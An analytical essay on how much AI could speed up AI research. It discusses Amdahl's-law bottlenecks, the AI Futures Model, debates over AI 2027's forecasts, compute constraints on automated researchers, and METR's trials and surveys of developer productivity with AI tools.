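The last column is the closest to serial uplift, and the two before it are closer to having more staff. In every column, most of the gain comes after most of the tasks have been automated. Automating the first half of the tasks raises the figure in the last column from 1 to 1.68, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 5.6 to 31.6.

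There is little evidence for the value of ρ. A commentary on *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, reports an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-written code and human review. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so 0.25 implies ρ = −3, while the AI Futures Project's ρ = −2 implies an elasticity of one third. At ρ = −3, the figures after the square root would be 1.59 instead of 1.68 at 50% automation, and 4.6 instead of 5.6 at 90%. These figures are reassuringly close, but the 0.25 estimate is for substitution between code and review, not between one coding task and another.

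The AI Futures Project published a new version of the model in August 2026. None of the changes it describes concerns ρ or the square root. The main change is a new way to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. The group now gives most weight to estimates of coding uplift and of how fast it is growing.

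A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. It also does so on Kwa's curve if effective compute grows at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that coding uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. The full model's median uplift for an Automated Coder is higher, at 32.

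The two forecasts differ on whether AI can eventually do every task. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve would level off above 100%, so AI can do every coding task at some finite level of capability. The group considers it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important ones. In Kwa's model, a small share of the work always remains for humans.

A steady uplift trend could also slow before then. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, finds it plausible that what he calls "epistemics and alignment" will hold back the Automated Coder. Weaknesses in these areas already reduce uplift, so today's trend should reflect them. But he thinks the trend may slow if these areas improve more slowly than technical skill and technical skill can't make up for the weaknesses.

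### Research taste

Everything so far in the AI Futures Model concerns coding. Choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them come in separately, as research taste. The model combines coding labour with computing power to get the rate at which a company can run experiments, and then multiplies:

research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

A company's taste is the average taste of its researchers, and AI replaces the people whose taste is worse than its own. While AI's taste is worse than every researcher's, it adds nothing to the company's taste, however many copies run. As its taste improves, it helps gradually, first replacing the researchers with the worst taste. This differs from coding, where a shortage in one task reduces the total. Doubling taste doubles research effort even if coding goes no faster.

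In the original model, a top researcher had 3.7 times the research taste of a median one. In the August 2026 version, Eli Lifland raised his estimate to 4 and expects AI's taste to improve slightly faster. His reason was a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 performed as well as expert humans, according to preliminary results. The evaluation used tasks with verifiable answers, so it may not show how well Claude Opus 5 chooses a research direction whose value takes a year to become clear.

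Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and he leaves out later research taste. In his model, if AI lacks taste, the tasks that require it would be part of the work that AI can't yet do, and Amdahl's law would apply to them as it does to any other task.

### Newman's objection to AI 2027

AI 2027 forecasts that AI systems reaching certain milestones will speed up AI research by very large factors. Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speed-ups leave almost no room for tasks without uplift. For each milestone, the table uses Amdahl's law to show how many hours of a pre-AI forty-hour week could have gone to such tasks if AI did everything else instantly.

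| Milestone in AI 2027 | Speed-up of AI R&D | Time left for tasks without uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 96 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | about 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | about 1 minute |

Newman points out that AI R&D involves much more than running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety, and he expects the list to grow. He imagines 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, with AI vastly better than people at 150, moderately better at 40, and no real help with 10. Those 10 would make up at least 1% of the work, so progress could speed up at most a hundredfold.

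A small remainder has a large effect on the forecast because the milestones are so far apart. As Newman reports them, AI 2027's median estimates for people working without AI and without more computing power are 3.4 years from the first milestone in the table to the second, nineteen years to the third and 95 to the last. If each stage ran at the speed-up of the milestone before it, these 117 years would shrink to about 1.8. If 5% of the work had no uplift, no stage could go more than twenty times faster, and the total would be 6.4 years. With 10% it would be about twelve. (AI 2027 has the speed-up rise during each stage, so its own figures differ.)

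Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that the weakest necessary skill defines each milestone. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat every human researcher at every research task, including whichever one would otherwise slow the research down. An AI that excels at 190 research activities but is hopeless at another ten hasn't reached the milestone, so AI 2027 wouldn't give it a 25-fold speed-up. Greenblatt added that an AI only slightly better than people at those ten could still do them thirty times faster.

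Newman agreed that speed helps with tasks the AI can do. But he expected that, for some time, AI would be too incompetent at some activities for many fast copies to be useful. This is what he had meant by saying that AI "doesn't provide uplift" for a task. For example, he said, people might still choose the experiments if many very fast AI systems chose them badly.

In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. He also said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. Both changes follow from Greenblatt's definition, which requires AI to be competent at every task. That removes the bottleneck after the milestone, but until then people still have to do the tasks AI can't.

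The superhuman coder is a partial exception. It only has to master engineering, so choosing experiments may still depend on people. Greenblatt accepted that Newman's objection applied to the speed-up at this milestone, but doubted that it would change the overall forecast much.

There is still disagreement about how long AI will be excellent at most research tasks and useless at a few. The limit those few tasks place on overall progress hardly matters if this period lasts six months, but it would apply to most of the research done before full automation if the period lasts ten years.

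Lifland, who also worked on AI 2027, expects the gap to be fairly short. He reasons that a coding task that takes people months has vague goals and intermediate steps that are hard to check, so an AI that can do it should be able to do much other work of that kind. Newman gives more weight to the difference between AI's benchmark scores and its usefulness in practice. He also doubts that anyone has listed all the tasks involved. Owen's list for Epoch AI centres on experiments, and Newman thinks it leaves out work such as creating evaluations, data sets and simulated environments for training.

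The AI Futures Project's revisions support Newman on the period before full automation. With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model put the superhuman coder five years later than AI 2027's model had. About two of those years came from modelling partial automation as speeding up progress less. AI 2027 had assumed that an AI halfway to the milestone in log effective compute would give half the milestone's speed-up on a log scale, or about 2.2x for a milestone worth 5x. The newer model assigns a smaller speed-up to AI systems that can do only some of the tasks. Amdahl's law explains only part of the change, however. The group had also neglected diminishing returns to software research, and half of the reduction in uplift came from correcting a bug.

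### Whether strength at one task makes up for weakness at another

AI 2027 anticipates the objection from Amdahl's law. It describes an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't speed up carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. It argues that progress could still more than double, because the experiments would be better. If choosing becomes instant, people can run twice as many experiments, which is the limit Amdahl's law sets. If each experiment is also worth three times as much, progress is six times as fast, because the law doesn't limit an experiment's value.

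Newman answered that progress isn't found by multiplying every activity together. Better experiments don't replace cleaning a data set or judging whether a new model gives good medical advice. The AI Futures Model makes a similar distinction. In it, research taste multiplies everything else, but more work on one coding task barely makes up for too little on another.

He also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well. P-Zero's preliminary results count somewhat against this, though only for choices whose results are easy to verify.

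How much good taste could help depends on how far AI can surpass people. Greenblatt guesses that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using computing power than the best employee. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap, on a logarithmic scale, would be a hundred times better. With Lifland's factor of 4 for taste, the same extrapolation gives a factor of 16.

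Even a factor of 16 from better taste would raise Newman's ceiling a good deal. A superintelligent AI researcher would then need only about 16x from working faster to reach 250x, so people could spend two and a half hours of the old week on tasks without uplift, not ten minutes. For a speed-up of 2,000x, they could spend about nineteen minutes. These rough figures ignore limits on computing power, but they show that better taste can make up for some weakness elsewhere, though not for an unavoidable task that takes a whole morning each week.

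A company can also reduce its need for the weak task. If diagnosing unstable runs took four hours of a 40-hour week and AI did everything else instantly, research would go ten times faster. If AI also chose training setups that became unstable half as often, research would go twenty times faster, even though AI was no better at diagnosis. Newman doubts that early systems would have the judgement to work around their own weaknesses this way. One commenter replied that it needn't take much judgement, since even evolution tries something else when one thing fails.

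Another commenter applied Amdahl's law to people instead, arguing that they are probably very bad at some part of AI research and that this part may be what makes it slow. Suppose 199 activities would take people a year each and one would take a hundred years, with all of them running side by side. An AI that was half as good as people at some of the 199, but a hundred times better at the slow one, would finish in two years instead of a hundred. Newman rejected this argument for AI R&D because he knew of no single activity that holds it back so severely, and he asked which one it was. The example does show that a task without uplift delays a programme little if that task was not the bottleneck.

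Once AI is at least as good as people at every task, Newman's argument no longer implies a limit on how much AI can speed up research. Greenblatt gives the example of pure mathematics, which he assumes needs no computing power for experiments. If the thousand best mathematicians each had a billion copies running at a thousand times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than a thousand times faster. AI research does need experiments, so he thinks anyone who doubts that it could speed up this much has to base their case on the shortage of computing power.

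## Limits that remain when the copies are competent

An AI company whose models were competent at research could run a great many copies of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On an AI research benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens for up to a day's work. If expert-level models cost no more to run than current ones, OpenAI could therefore run about twenty million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of two million to 200 million.

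Research would not go millions of times faster, because experiments also need chips, some steps can't start until others finish, and researchers often duplicate each other's work.

### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about how much a large and competent AI workforce would help. They imagined their company replacing each employee with 30 copies, all as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labour. The copies would run on extra chips, and computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

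| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 2x to 2.5x for 10 years' worth, 3x for 30 |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly far more | 20x for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10x | 10x for 3 years' worth, 2.5x to 3.3x for 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x for 3 years' worth, 5x to 10x for 10 |

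Forethought puts the overall range at 2 to 20 times. Most of the researchers thought the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for chips, so more labour would not speed things up enormously. Another said models could still improve in several places, such as their architecture and training data, but that every change would need testing. One also doubted that a company could divide the work among so many researchers, who might end up reviewing each other's code all day.

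The researchers disagreed most about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. One thought experiments would go 5% faster if none had bugs, while two others thought they would go two to five times faster. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a bug, since one researcher included experiments that turn out to address the wrong question. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments use little compute, and people spend most of the time on them writing code, which the copies would do quickly. But some techniques only work at large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, works for GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

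These are guesses by five people from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent those of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Kwa's model gives a similar range, with a speed-up of 2 to 11 times from a 900-fold increase in labour. The model also rests on guesses, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing experiments

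A good researcher can sometimes run fewer experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. If enough thinking could always replace experiments, a shortage of chips would never stop competent copies from speeding up research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024.

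They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, the same measure that the AI Futures Model uses for coding tasks. If it is above 1, research effort can keep growing with labour alone, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits how far research effort can grow.

The first estimate was 2.58, well above 1. The second, based on how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, was −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, and this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

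The same history produced both results. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing power can substitute for people. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests they couldn't do without those experiments.

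The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The two estimates may define research differently, but they are far apart.

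### The slow company

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | As at a leading AI company | All world-class |
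| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who work fifty times as fast as people for a year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess is a speedup of about twentyfold. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to be barely faster than NormalCorp has to explain why SlowCorp would be so much slower than NormalCorp.

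Staff numbers rise fivefold from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers to allow for diminishing returns. If output is proportional to staff numbers raised to the power 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, each increase multiplies output by about 3.

One objection is that the gains from labour may flatten out just where companies are now. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. To see how this could happen in research, let L be labour and C computing power, both equal to 1 today, and suppose

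speed of research = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C)

With a tenth of the labour, research runs at 18% of its present speed, which would put SlowCorp in serious trouble. Ten times the labour makes research only 1.8 times faster, and even unlimited labour can't more than double its speed, so AutomatedCorp would gain little.

But this depends on where the company starts. If C is 100 rather than 1, so that chips are plentiful relative to people, ten times the labour makes research 9.2 times faster. Greenblatt doubts that today's companies happen to be at the point where gains flatten. The computing power available for machine learning research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years to 2025, so the field has worked with very different ratios of chips to people. Companies also can't hire people who work much faster at any price, so they may have less labour than they would like.

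Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests a reply. The largest models grew enormously over the same years, so the number of experiments a company could run at close to that size may have changed much less than its computing power did.

Another version of the objection is that researchers already get nearly as much out of their chips as anyone could. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that aliens with the same chips but fifty times slower than people could believe the same about themselves and be wrong. Both authors accept that the gains must level off eventually, but they see no reason to think this happens at human speed. This is a good reply to anyone who is confident of a limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

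Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that a week may also be too short to start a serious project. Some of SlowCorp's trouble would then come from being rushed, and the extra decades would help AutomatedCorp less than the missing months hurt SlowCorp.

### Steps that must wait

Greenblatt and Lifland warn that AutomatedCorp's fifty years don't give it time for very long experiments, because its chips run for only one year. It could do a five-year training run on 50,000 chips only if the work could be spread over 2.5 million chips and finished in a tenth of a year. An experiment that takes ten days feels like 500 days to researchers who work fifty times as fast as people.

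Such waits could matter a good deal. Suppose a project needs ten experiments that each take a week, and nobody can design the next until the previous one finishes. The project takes at least ten weeks, even if thinking takes no time and chips are free. More chips let a company run more such projects at once, but Trammell points out that shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips.

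The longest wait is usually for a new model to train, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. A company can avoid some of this wait by improving a model it has already trained, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that plausible workarounds for such delays could still allow a rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these waits would slow research.

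### Dividing the work and recombining it

Copies can also waste effort by repeating each other's work. Suppose a team has a hundred equally promising ideas to test, and a hundred copies each choose one at random. On average, they test only about 63 different ideas. If their shared training draws them all to the same ten, they test at most ten, however many copies the company adds. A coordinator could assign each copy a different idea so that all hundred are tested, but an extra copy would still have nothing to test until the results led to new ideas.

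Trammell thinks the standard models of research underestimate this problem. They include diminishing returns, such as the square-root penalty in the AI Futures Model, but assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. With a square root, each doubling makes progress 41% faster, whether a company goes from ten researchers to twenty or from ten million to twenty million.

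He considers this implausible at the extremes. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. At any moment, he argues, there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use:

effective research input = the smaller of (research input available, research input that current methods can put to use)

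The second quantity depends on what Trammell calls *parallelization technology*, meaning the tools and methods for splitting up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. Under the square-root rule, a project with a million copies would be a thousand times as fast as a single copy if it could use them all, but only a hundred times as fast if its methods could use just ten thousand.

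His argument depends mainly on how quickly new technology raises this limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, it never binds, and the standard forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress can still accelerate explosively, though the acceleration takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

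AI copies would have some advantages over human researchers here. New copies can start with everything an earlier one knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal, but only once. But today's copies are too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may, however, learn to train copies that think differently.

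Hardly anyone has studied the parameter. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time, to see when extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit.

### Replacing the copies with experts

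When extra copies add little to a task, one can find out why by imagining the same number of competent human experts in their place. The experts know the project, work as fast as the copies, and have the same chips for experiments. If the work would go faster with the experts, the copies lacked competence. Otherwise, the limit is computing power, waiting or duplicated work, and a model as good as the experts would not help either.

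Further changes can then show which of these limits applies. If more chips would speed up the work, it is short of computing power. If only finishing each experiment sooner would speed it up, the delay comes from waiting for experiments. If the experts keep duplicating each other's work, they need better coordination.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar distinction into an economic model. *Efficiency* is how much an AI gets done per unit of computing power on tasks it can do, and *capability* is the share of tasks it can do.

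The AI copies fail to help with the unstable training run because they lack competence. Even one expert could take over the diagnosis from the researcher, and several could investigate different causes at once. The strongest models still have this problem. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

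Suppose a team has to test forty learning-rate schedules, which control how quickly a model adjusts during training. Each test takes a week, and the team has enough chips to run four at a time. AI already sets up the tests and reads the results without trouble. The job takes ten weeks, and adding a thousand experts would not shorten it. Ten times as many chips would cut it to one week, but more than that would not help, because each test still takes a week.

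Progress that depends on large experiments can be limited by both competence and computing power. Suppose a company has 200 ideas and enough chips to test ten of them each quarter. Two of the ten that its research lead picks usually work. The AI's choices are worse than hers, so she ignores them. A panel of better experts might pick four that work, which would double the company's progress and show that the AI lacked competence. But a thousand more experts would hardly improve on the panel's choices, and the company could still run only ten tests. If it doubled its chips instead, and the lead's next ten choices were as good as her first ten, it would also get four successes. With both the panel and the extra chips, it might get eight.

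In this case, better judgement works like extra computing power. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, measures it as a multiplier on computing power and estimates that in recent models the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model had assumed about 8 points. The faster rate raises the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate without limit from 51% to 88%. However, *TasteVal* measures only some of the skills that make up research taste, so the 88% also depends on an assumption about the others.

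## Experiments and surveys on people working with AI

To measure how much AI helps, METR timed developers in early 2025 on their own tasks, allowing AI on some and not on others. The developers thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down. Companies have long since replaced the models the developers used, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. But as of spring 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared people's beliefs about AI's effect on their work with a measurement of that effect on the same people.

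### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. Sixteen developers listed real bugs and features to work on in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers first estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

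Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated a 20% cut. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

In Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025), Steve Newman argues against several explanations that would make the result spurious. The developers might have worked harder without AI to beat the machine, but the effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and it didn't. They might have abandoned tedious tasks when they couldn't use AI, but they left only 13 tasks unfinished, divided evenly between the two conditions. They reported their own working times, but the lengths of their screen recordings gave a similar result.

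Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The evidence was mixed or missing for ten others and pointed against the remaining six. The trial was too small to test so many explanations, so even the five are tentative.

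Most of these factors fit the break-even condition p > v/T. An expert needs little time to do a task by hand, which lowers T. Unwritten knowledge and a large, complicated codebase make AI attempts less likely to succeed, which lowers p. These projects also had strict standards for code, which probably raised v. The developers seemed to lose more time on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had saved him three hours on them. Another said that no agent could do better than him in a specialised part of the code he maintained himself.

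In the recordings that METR labelled, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI output. Even if every answer had arrived instantly and nothing else had changed, tasks would still have taken about 14% longer than without AI.

### How misjudging p or v costs time

The developers were free to ignore the AI, but they would still use it and lose time if they overestimated the chance of success or underestimated how long each attempt would take.

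Suppose a task takes a developer 120 minutes by hand. She expects to spend 31 minutes prompting the AI, waiting and checking its attempt, and she thinks it has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, she will do the task herself. Her expected time is 31 + 0.5 × 120, or 91 minutes, which is 24% less than without AI, as the developers forecast. The other rows of the table show mistakes that would turn this saving into the 19% slowdown METR measured.

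| | Chance of success | Minutes spent on the attempt | Expected total | Change from 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she expects | 50% | 31 | 91 | −24% |
| She overrated p | 7% | 31 | 143 | +19% |
| She underrated v | 50% | 83 | 143 | +19% |
| She misjudged both | 30% | 59 | 143 | +19% |

Either mistake would have to be very large to explain the result by itself, so a combination seems more likely. There is some evidence for both. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. A task can involve many such changes, so the 44% is not an estimate of p for a whole task. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code himself.

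People might overlook other delays besides reviewing AI output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took about 9% of the developers' time, or 13% including waiting. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and this extra time was about 16% of the total spent on them, so reviewing and waiting don't explain all of it. AI was also supposed to save time on writing code, which leaves even more time to explain. Prompting took up some of it, and developers were also idle for a slightly larger share of their time when they could use AI.

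The developers misjudged how much difference AI would make, though they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't. Practice may not correct their mistakes about AI, because a developer who has done a task with it never finds out how long the task would have taken without it.

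### The follow-up, and the tasks it missed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they came to regard the second trial's data as unreliable. METR (2026) published the raw estimates anyway, and they are shown below with those from the first trial.

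| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw data are compatible with no average effect, but the data probably understate how much AI helped. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

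Suppose a developer has a hundred tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for fifty of them and does nothing for the rest, so it cuts her total time by 25%. If she withholds from a trial half of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial measures a 17% cut. If she withholds all of them, it measures no change. The more that developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most, the more the trial's result reflects tasks without uplift. A trial also understates uplift if the developers AI helps most refuse to take part.

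This assumes that people know where AI helps, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. A reanalysis of the published data offers weak evidence that they do. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated an average speed-up of 6% overall. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. The developer who gained most had a speed-up of 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best results in the sample, which raised the average to about 20%. TFD chose values that favour large effects and did not estimate the uncertainty, so this is a rough indication of how much selection could matter.

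Task times were also hard to measure, because developers who used several agents often worked on something else while an agent was busy, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. METR still thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

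METR considered several other designs. One would let some developers use AI on all their tasks and others on none, so they would have less reason to hold back tasks. But more people would refuse to take part, and the measurements would be less precise. Another would give everyone the same task, which METR tried in a pilot study published in November 2026.

In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

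Everyone in the pilot could use AI, so people who rely on it had less reason to decline to take part. But this design only measures how much better one model is than another, not how much either adds to a person working alone. If the two models had done equally well, both might have given a tenfold uplift, or neither might have given any. The task also suits AI, because running the script shows whether an attempt made it faster. A result on such a task is weak evidence about diagnosing an unstable training run, where a person may have to judge each suggestion.

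### What people report

Surveys avoid the problem of making people work without AI, but they rely on people's impressions. In METR's survey of February to April 2026, technical workers reported larger gains in speed than in value. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers.

The survey asked three questions about value: how long respondents would have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI; how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The answers to the first and third should have matched, but often didn't. METR also expected larger numbers for copies than for time, because dividing work among people is inefficient, but found no clear difference. Respondents may not have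 thought hard about which kind of uplift each question meant.

METR thinks the gap between speed and value arises partly because people take on less valuable tasks that AI has made quick. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of her week building a website with AI, and it would have taken thirty times as long without. Her speed on everything she does that week has gone up by a factor of at least

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

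even if AI gave her no uplift in the other nine tenths of the week. The website may be worth very little to her research. METR was surprised that the gap it found between speed and value wasn't larger.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Respondents put their uplift at about 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. METR notes that the first figure is close to what the developers in its early trial believed at the time, but those developers were wrong. The survey covered a different and broader group, so 1.3x may be right for that group, but agreement between two sets of self-reports is weak evidence that either is accurate.

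METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned caution from the trial or become too cautious, or AI may help less with their work. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed gains in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those who did may have had unusual experience or views.

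The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how large the errors in self-reports could be. Developers believed that AI cut their task time by 20%, which implies an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If survey respondents overstated uplift by the same factor, a reported 2x would be about 1.3x, and a reported 1.4x would be slightly below 1x. The factor may well differ for other people and newer tools, but with errors of this size, a modest reported gain is compatible with no uplift.

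Companies' own surveys have the same weakness. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, suspected that these figures were inflated. A year later, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If they overestimated by a factor of 1.5, they would still be eight times as productive, so doubts about that figure have to rest on a larger error or on the difference between speed and value.

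### Greenblatt's exchange question

Ryan Greenblatt's definition of serial uplift suggests that surveys would do better to ask researchers what general speed-up they would accept in exchange for losing their AI tools. This discourages them from counting only the tasks where AI is impressive. A general speed-up of 1.2x would shorten the researcher's diagnosis of the unstable run from sixteen hours to about thirteen, while her AI tools don't shorten it at all. She has to weigh that saving against the time she saves on charts, which AI makes in a tenth of the time. The website that would have taken her thirty times as long without AI counts only for what it is worth to her. If AI gave her no uplift on any task, she would give it up for even a tiny general speed-up.

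The answer should equal what METR calls uplift in value, which was about 1.41 for METR's engineer with his documents and pull requests. If he had no AI but worked 1.41 times faster at everything, he could write about 5.7 of each, which is worth as much as his day with AI. If he were asked instead how much faster AI made that day's work, the answer would be 1.5, because the day contains more of the tasks that AI is good at.

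However, people still have to imagine a world without AI, and they can get it wrong. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI gave them an uplift of 1.25 on their tasks. If they had been offered a speed-up of 1.1 on those tasks in exchange for giving up their AI tools, they would presumably have refused, although they would have been better off accepting.

Some surveys have asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep them for a month, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers would trade a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. METR considers its own figure weak evidence. Answers varied widely, with some people offering more than their whole salary, and an AI model had estimated the salaries. Employees also don't receive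 most of the value of their work, so their employers might be willing to pay much more. METR suggests asking employers instead, and making the offer real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

### Few copies and broad averages

None of these studies tested whether large numbers of copies would help. The trials had developers work with AI as they normally would, and the tools in METR's first trial generated little text compared with what was possible. Becker and colleagues think more computing power per task might have made the AI more reliable. An open-source project with good tests could also have filtered a thousand attempts before anyone read them, so a 19% slowdown with one assistant doesn't rule out a speedup with many.

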